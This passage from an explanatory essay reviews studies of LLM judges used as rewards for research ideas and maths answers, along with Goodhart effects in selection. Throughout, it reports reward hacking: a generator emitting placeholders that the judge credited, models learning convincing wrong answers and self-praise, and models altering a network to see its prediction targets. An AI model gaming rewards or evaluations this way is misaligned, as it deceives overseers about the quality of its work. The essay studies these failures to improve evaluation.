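The paper describes the model as producing placeholders intentionally, but the training rule explains the behaviour without assuming intent. The model's instructions included a template with bracketed text where the idea belonged, so the model may occasionally have copied something similar by accident. While real ideas were receiving almost no reward, an approved placeholder would often have been the only success in its group of eight outputs and received the full advantage of 0.875. Each update then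 made placeholders more common. Once all eight outputs were approved placeholders, every advantage was zero, so the reward did not push the model back towards real ideas.

Other models have ended up in a similar state. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because the model can't learn to cause them. But if a particular output reliably triggers an error, the model can learn to keep producing that output, which can ruin the whole run. In an experiment on arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared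 with 85.6% under a correct checker.

### Judges that debate

Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with three copies of the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Two act as analysts. Each breaks the published method into parts, checks which parts appear in the idea, and responds to the other's assessment. The third copy, the evaluator, reads the discussion and decides the reward. In one example, an analyst recommended rejecting an idea because it left out a proof and an application. The other analyst argued that these were secondary and that the idea included the central method. The first then agreed to approve it.

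To compare judges, seven experts labelled 177 examples, each with a question, an abstract and a generated idea. The single judge had a precision of 0.85, meaning the experts agreed with 85% of its approvals. One analyst working alone scored 0.906, and the debating judges scored 1.00 in all five repetitions.

The debating judges had a perfect score but approved only 30% of the real matches, compared with 49% for the single judge, and their overall accuracy was lower (0.78 against 0.82). Salimi and colleagues deliberately accepted this tradeoff because they consider missing a good idea less harmful than rewarding an exploit.

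Based on the published figures, about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches. The single judge approved about 32 ideas in each repetition, about 5 of them wrongly, while the debating judges approved about 17, all correctly. With so few approvals, small differences in precision mean little. Panels with two, four and six analysts had perfect precision, but a panel with three scored 0.962, or less than one false approval per repetition. Salimi and colleagues also used these same examples to pick the winner from 13 arrangements, so its perfect score may be partly due to luck.

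Even taken at face value, zero false approvals among about 121 non-matches means the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 300 false rewards over 300,000 ideas, and one type of output that the judge reliably approves by mistake can be enough to dominate what the generator produces in a training run.

That calculation also assumes that future ideas will resemble the 177. They probably won't, because training moves the generator towards whatever the judge gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The 177 examples came from earlier training runs, and Salimi and colleagues used them to assess every change to the judge. The test therefore shows that the final judge resists the exploits they had already found, but gives little evidence about others. In a stronger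 test, developers would tune the judge without seeing one type of exploit, then check whether the finished judge catches it.

It is also unclear how much of the repair came from debate. The analysts are now told not to write an idea themselves if the text is just a placeholder. That instruction alone may have closed the placeholder exploit, leaving the debate to catch subtler false matches. Adding judges generally helps less than one would expect from their number, because they make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, votes from nine leading models carry only about as much information as two independent votes, and votes from copies of one model probably carry less.

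### What a match with published work rewards

Each paper in the training set was new when it appeared. Salimi and colleagues also tried to exclude papers published before the model's training cutoff, so that it couldn't get the reward by reproducing something from its training data. In that sense, the model is rewarded for anticipating what good researchers did next.

But the reward is 0 for an idea they didn't have. If the model answers the question about proteins with a graph neural network, it gets 1, but if it proposes a cheaper method that nobody has tried, it gets 0, even if that method would work better. The most original ideas are therefore the least likely to be rewarded. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known literature over new directions.

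Experts nevertheless rated the trained model's ideas as more novel than the untrained model's. On a scale from 1 to 5, its ideas for 30 open questions from doctoral students averaged 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model. Expected effectiveness was also higher (3.38 compared with 2.93), while feasibility was slightly lower (3.13 compared with 3.29). This may be because the untrained model gives generic answers, and learning to match specific recent methods makes it more inventive by comparison. But some of the gain may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel, which the untrained model apparently didn't do.

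### Approval and truth in school mathematics

Nobody can say exactly how many of the rewarded research ideas were good. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the gap between a judge's approval and correctness on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each problem and then judged them without seeing the correct one. Training then taught it to prefer answers like those it had approved over answers like those it had rejected.

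After two rounds, the judge's approval rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge now approved 938 of 1,000 answers, but only about 202 were correct, so it approved at least 736 wrong ones.

A persuasive answer is enough to win approval because the judge sees only the answer. Suppose the model writes four wrong answers and the judge approves the two that look most plausible. Training then makes the model's next answers more like those two, and nothing in the process favours a correct answer over a convincing mistake. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept the rest of the procedure the same, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's approval was not inflated.

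More than one judge made these mistakes. Zhou gave the answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which approved an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one training run and 65% on average over three. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. The wrong answers that fooled the original judge had become shorter on average, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, so a limit on length wouldn't have helped.

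Zhou's main result comes from a deliberately difficult setting, where the model had to answer without reasoning at length. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason normally, it got about 84% right before training, and the gap after training was only 0.09. Research ideas are probably closer to the difficult setting, since many new hypotheses turn out to be false.

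Picking outputs by a judge's score can widen the gap between the judge's approval and real success even without training. Zhou also had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one the judge rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. An agent that generates many ideas and keeps the one its judge rates highest is doing the same kind of search.

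### A repair that needs an answer

The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject anything uncertain. Requiring it to write down its own answer before using the one under review, and to approve only if the two matched, cut false approvals to 1.2%. In a more thorough version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer at all. Zhou used this version as the training reward, and it approved none of about 380 wrong answers. It didn't make the model better at mathematics, but it stopped approval from diverging from accuracy.

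The exploit in Salimi and colleagues' experiment was possible because the judge wrote its own idea, compared that idea with the abstract, and gave the generator credit for it. Zhou's judge also writes its own answer, but it compares that answer with the model's, so a placeholder would fail.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer can be matched exactly. When the judge was a smaller model that usually got the coding problems wrong, this made it slightly less reliable. A research question rarely has a single correct answer, and if it is worth asking, the judge doesn't know the answer yet. A judge that wrote its own idea first and approved only matching ones would reward agreement with itself rather than novelty. Salimi and colleagues' abstracts serve as an answer key, but the judge still has to decide whether two descriptions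 amount to the same method, and the exploits took advantage of that decision.

### Rubrics, length and impressive wording

Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could instead commit to a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had already used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. They extracted the rubrics from published papers and used a frozen copy of the original model to grade the plans. The plans quickly grew longer, because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy each item. Goel and colleagues therefore limited them to 750 words.

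The limit didn't stop the padding completely. The grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's scores stopped rising with them, and the later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Machine learning experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, but considered them more feasible in only 36% and clearer in only 44%.

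In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate a judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions and examined the rubric items that the judge had newly started to credit. With a weak judge, the share of these items that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Salimi and colleagues used, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about 18% of all wrongly credited items, the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never stated, a milder version of what happened with the placeholder.

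The stronger training judge didn't solve the whole problem. On the medical questions, leading models grading by the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with that judge in 86% of cases. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers in 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and very little was for leaving out errors or padding.

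Judges can also have preferences that no rubric mentions. A preference for longer answers is common, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found it in only some model families. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences to see how training exploits them. They added a bonus to the judge's score if an answer praised itself, contained certain words or blessings, or followed a particular format. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the experiment that rewarded self-praise on health questions, the model's test score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after it, whereas training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

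A developer who doesn't know the judge's preferences can still look for signs of exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the outputs during training and checks whether the two scores diverge. If one judge were too generous by a fixed amount, the gap between the scores would stay constant, so a widening gap suggests gaming. Gaming may still occur without a widening gap, because the same outputs can fool both judges. In Zhou's experiments, a larger judge not used in training also accepted a growing share of the wrong answers as training went on.

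### Predicting the first exploit

A developer could also try to find a judge's weaknesses before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that knowing what the judge wrongly accepts isn't enough, because the model can only learn from outputs that it actually produces. They combine the two in a measure called exposure:

exposure = outputs per step · frequency of the pattern · judge's acceptance rate

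Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. Of these, 0.5% are just a lone bracket, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, so the bracket earns about 1.2 rewards per step. Another 3% are a bare claim that the answer is correct, which the judge accepts 40% of the time, so the claim earns about 3.1. The measure predicts that the model will exploit the bare claim first, even though the judge is more likely to accept a lone bracket.

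Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a small model, seven judges and 14 known patterns. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, the more accurate of two related judges was exploited in all three runs, and the other in only one.

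Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group and so gets a large advantage. Guessing a paper's method is also very hard, and Salimi and colleagues' stricter judge makes it harder because it rejects most real matches too. That judge should accept fewer exploits, but training will more strongly reinforce any it does accept.

The patterns were so rare in the untrained model that Lyu and colleagues had to add them by fine-tuning it first. The measure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later. And someone has to think of a pattern before measuring its exposure. Salimi and colleagues could have counted how often their untrained model wrote a placeholder and how often the judge approved one, but they didn't know placeholders worked until they read the rewarded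 outputs.

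## Do highly rated ideas produce better research?

A high rating is only a prediction that an idea will turn out well, even if no generator is exploiting the judge. The direct way to test this is to rate ideas, carry them out and rate the results. Researchers at Stanford did this in two linked studies, with human experts as the judges.

### More novel on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. Every idea was a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as social bias or computer code. For each human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The agent had written 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and had ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

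A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and the reviewers didn't know who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The reviewers also rated the agent's ideas as more exciting (5.19 against 4.55) and slightly less feasible (6.34 against 6.61), but only the difference in novelty was statistically significant in every test.

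The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The agent submitted the ideas it had ranked highest from a large pool.

The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10).

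### After a hundred hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a randomly chosen idea on one of them. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got one from the agent. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

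The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas before and after the work.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas went from ahead to behind on all four, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the human ideas were better.

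Experts who read only the proposals predicted the effectiveness scores of the human ideas almost exactly on average, but their predictions for the model's ideas were nearly two points too high. They often assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether it worked. For example, one of the model's methods, Empathetic Cascading Networks, turned out to be little better than a basic prompt for empathy.

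Some of the model's ideas were also too ambitious for a short project. Six of the 24 called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate the outputs, and the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Another idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. But the result stayed the same when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas that called for human raters, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the drop.

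Novelty scores also fell by a full point, although failing doesn't make a method less new. The second group of reviewers spent longer on each review (an average of 53 minutes, compared with 32), so they may have noticed more overlap with earlier work.

Within each group, ideas' first and second overall scores were barely correlated (−0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones). In samples this small, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the first scores may have been weakly informative or useless. The studies also cover only prompting methods and a model from 2024.

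*HindSight* (2026) compares ideas with later publications instead. Ideas that a language-model judge rated as more novel tended to resemble later published work less (a correlation of −0.29). Some of this is unavoidable, because other researchers are less likely to come up with a truly original idea. The judge's feasibility ratings were positively correlated with resemblance to later work (0.25).

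### Hypotheses with answers in a table

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, report a more encouraging result from a setting where a computer can look up whether a hypothesis is true. They used NAS-Bench-201, a public table of the accuracy of every neural network in a small family. The networks differ in which of five operations each of six connections carries. Each hypothesis is that a particular change to one connection helps more, or less, when some condition holds. A hypothesis counts as true if the effect is in the stated direction and at least 2 percentage points on each of three image datasets. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 meet this standard.

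Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and then, in a separate step, kept ten. Its instructions were to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Two other Claude models had already rated every possible claim without seeing the results, and Yang and Shi adjusted these ratings to fit how often such claims are true. They scored each set of ten by how far it exceeded this panel's expectations:

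R = Σ (truth − panel's probability)

Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A claim that the panel gives a 30% chance of being true adds 0.7 to the score if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false.

| | True claims out of ten | True claims the panel expected | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims written directly | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Ten claims selected from 30 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

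Selection raised R by 1.77 per set in a test that Yang and Shi registered before making its 24 runs. Only about 0.4 of the gain came from having more true claims. The rest came from choosing claims that the panel considered less likely but that were still true. When Sonnet instead kept the ten most likely claims from its drafts, R was no higher than with direct writing.

The gain depends on a small number of claims. The 24 runs selected 240 claims, but only 93 were distinct, and the gain almost disappears without the ten that contributed most. The largest contribution came from avoiding a popular false claim that missed the 2-point threshold on one dataset by 0.07 points. Yang and Shi tested the whole procedure only with Sonnet and only on this table. When they applied the selection rule to claims by GPT-6 Astra, it helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench, a similar table of neural-network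 settings. The models' training data may have included information about both tables.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to slower research. Sonnet was unusually accurate on this subject, since 79% of its direct claims were true, compared with 11% of random ones. The selection rule came from an optimiser, a language model that tried different instructions and favoured those that produced true but unexpected claims. This was possible because the table already held every answer. Each claim about a new drug would need a trial, so nobody could search for a good rule this way. A rule found using a table might work elsewhere, but Yang and Shi say the most important question they leave open is whether it would.

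### The best of a hundred ideas

As the earlier example of choosing from ten ideas showed, selection can help even when the score is poor. With 100 ideas, and bell curves again for both scores and true values, the highest score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The idea's value will usually be less impressive:

expected value of the top idea = r · its score

Value and score are both in standard deviations above the mean, and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.35, the highest correlation Bao and colleagues found between a model judge's scores and scientists' ratings, the top idea has an expected value of about 0.9. That is better than a random choice, but the idea's score is 1.6 standard deviations higher, almost three times its expected value. Nobody has measured the correlation between score and research value, and it could easily be lower than 0.35.

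This may explain part of the drop in the Stanford study. The model's ideas were selected by ranking about 200 per topic, while each researcher submitted just one. If the ranking favoured the same superficial strengths that later impressed the reviewers, the scores of the model's ideas would drop more, even if the two sets of ideas were equally good on average.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 ideas would change the performance of existing programs, then compared the predictions with the measured changes. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the results, so the idea it rated highest in a large pool would deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea. For Kimi K3, the figure was 36%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task, and GPT-6 Astra's predictions ranged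 from very good to almost worthless.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a research agent. Bansal and colleagues wanted a good spread of outcomes, so they asked for half of the ideas to be ones meant to make performance worse. An agent chooses among ideas that are all supposed to help, and those are harder to tell apart.

### When the largest errors win

As in the first section's account of Goodhart's law, each score is an idea's value plus an error. The formula for the top idea assumes that these errors follow a bell curve, which has light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. Under that assumption, if the correlation is 0.35, only about 12% of a top idea's lead in score comes from value, and the rest is error. But that share stays the same however high the score is, so a higher score still means a better idea on average.

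Heavy-tailed errors are also usually small, but huge ones occur far more often. The table shows how much this matters. In both columns, values follow a bell curve and the score's correlation with value is 0.35. In the last column, the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so doubling the size of an already large error makes it only about eight times rarer.

| Ideas to choose from | Expected value of the top idea, light tails | Expected value of the top idea, heavy tails |
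|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

A larger search finds a better idea when the tails are light, but when they are heavy, an agent would do better to choose from 10 ideas than from 10,000. The winner among 10,000 typically scores too high for any plausible value to explain, so its score almost certainly contains a huge error and its value is close to average. A developer who knew only the correlation couldn't tell which case applied, because the correlation is 0.35 in both columns.

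*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for errors that are independent of value. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, the average value of the ideas that pass eventually falls back to the average of all ideas as the pass mark rises. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value of the ideas that pass keeps rising as the pass mark rises.

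El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when values lie between 0 and 1 and the scores have heavy-tailed errors, score and value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Choosing the highest scorer is then worse than choosing at random from the top group. As a rough guide for such errors, they calculate that selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

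Picking the highest-scoring ideas can also be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which score errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but the worst ideas have the heaviest-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the selected ideas falls without limit. Similar errors occur in research. A program that is worthless as a discovery can get a nearly perfect result if it accidentally reads the answers to its own test.

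It isn't clear whether real judges' errors have light or heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models and found mostly light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have light tails too. The errors also probably aren't independent of value. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't make an enormous error, but that limit offers little protection if worthless outputs can earn the maximum reward, as the placeholder in the previous section did.

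### A generator that raises the error

These results assume a fixed supply of ideas. But a generator can learn habits that raise its scores without improving its ideas, as the placeholder showed. Light-tailed errors don't prevent this, because the generator's high scores no longer depend on a large error occurring by chance.

Yang and Shi measured a case of this by rerunning their optimiser, this time rewarding it for a judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The optimiser rewrote the generator's instructions without retraining the generator. The new instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", even though these were the types most often true.

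When Claude Opus generated claims about HPOBench, the judge's average rating rose from 8.2 to 10.0 out of 20, but the share of true claims fell from 90% to 42%. Across three generators and both tables, the share fell by between 46% and 68%. The ban caused some of this drop by pushing the generators towards claims that are rarely true. But on HPOBench, the new claims were also true much less often than direct claims of the same type (at most 43%, against at least 80%). Yang and Shi tested only one set of instructions from one run of the optimiser, so the drop could be smaller in other cases.

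Even R, which depends on whether claims are true, sometimes rose when a smaller share of them were true. For Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, R rose by 0.88 while the share of true claims fell from 79% to 43%. A false claim lowers R only slightly if the panel also doubted it, so a generator can raise R by making many doubtful claims and getting a few of them right. Yang and Shi therefore count a higher R as an improvement only if the share of true claims is at least 80% of its earlier level.

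### Rewarding executed results

A developer can run the experiment and reward the result instead of relying on a judge's forecast. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One language model proposes ideas, and the same model or another turns each idea into changes to an existing program. The system runs the changed programs in parallel and returns their results. In each round of the search, some new ideas are variations on earlier successes and others are meant to be completely different.

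The system had two tasks. One was to improve a method for training a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The other was to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The table gives the best results after ten rounds.

| Task | Starting method | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
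| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a student on a Stanford course, and the human result for training time came from a public competition. Both searches clearly improved on the starting method, but the search for shorter training time remained far behind the human result. The 69.4% is the highest of hundreds of results on the same validation problems, so it probably slightly overstates how well the method works, just as a judge's top score overstates how good an idea is.

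Executing ideas removes the advantage of merely sounding good. Empathetic Cascading Networks would have received little reward, and a placeholder would have received none. Models can still game the evaluation, though. During early development, they several times changed the network so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then fixed the evaluation settings and made the network predict one token, or piece of a word, at a time. In the mathematics task, they put the scoring code where the system couldn't change it, much as Lenat had protected part of Eurisko.

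A different problem appeared when the researchers used the results to train the model that proposed ideas. In the mathematics task, the average result rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, counting failed programs as zero, but the best result in each round didn't improve. In the other task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 by round 68. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged versions of the network saved during training.

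Both ideas reliably earned some reward, so the model wasn't exploiting an error. Complicated ideas more often led to code that failed and earned nothing, so training favoured ideas that were easy to program. This is closer to degeneration than to gaming, because the reward increasingly went to repeated findings. It also undermines selection, because if 119 of 128 proposals are versions of two ideas, the agent has only about eleven ideas to choose from.

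Execution is also expensive. Testing 128 ideas at once in the second task took 1,024 graphics processors for up to 25 minutes, so 68 rounds could use about 29,000 processor-hours. Hiring people costs more per idea. At the rates Si and colleagues paid in the 2025 study, 103 hours of work and a completion bonus come to about $2,700 for each idea, before any computing costs. Using forecasts like those Bansal and colleagues tested to choose which ideas to run could reduce the cost, but it would bring back some of the forecaster's errors.

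*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that the result of executing an idea also depends on the skill of whoever carries it out. In the mathematics task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. A good idea that the coding model can't implement scores zero, just as a bad one does. The implementer's skill may matter less for simpler ideas and newer models. When Bansal and colleagues had two models each implement the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result with both models.

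The biggest limitation is that most research has no quick test. Execution rewards need a starting method, an agreed measure of success and an experiment that a machine can run. *FARS* (2026) describes a deployed research system that considers only AI and machine learning ideas that it can test automatically, within a fixed computing budget and without people labelling data. Those rules would exclude the six ideas that needed native speakers or other human raters, along with clinical trials and most laboratory work. They would also exclude a new mathematical definition, whose worth may depend on what others later prove with it.

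Even in machine learning, an improvement to a small model may disappear in a large one, and Si and colleagues didn't test whether theirs would hold in larger models. They suggest adding novelty and interestingness to the reward so that the search finds more insightful ideas. A developer would again need a way to score those qualities, and the search would again favor ideas that the score overrates.
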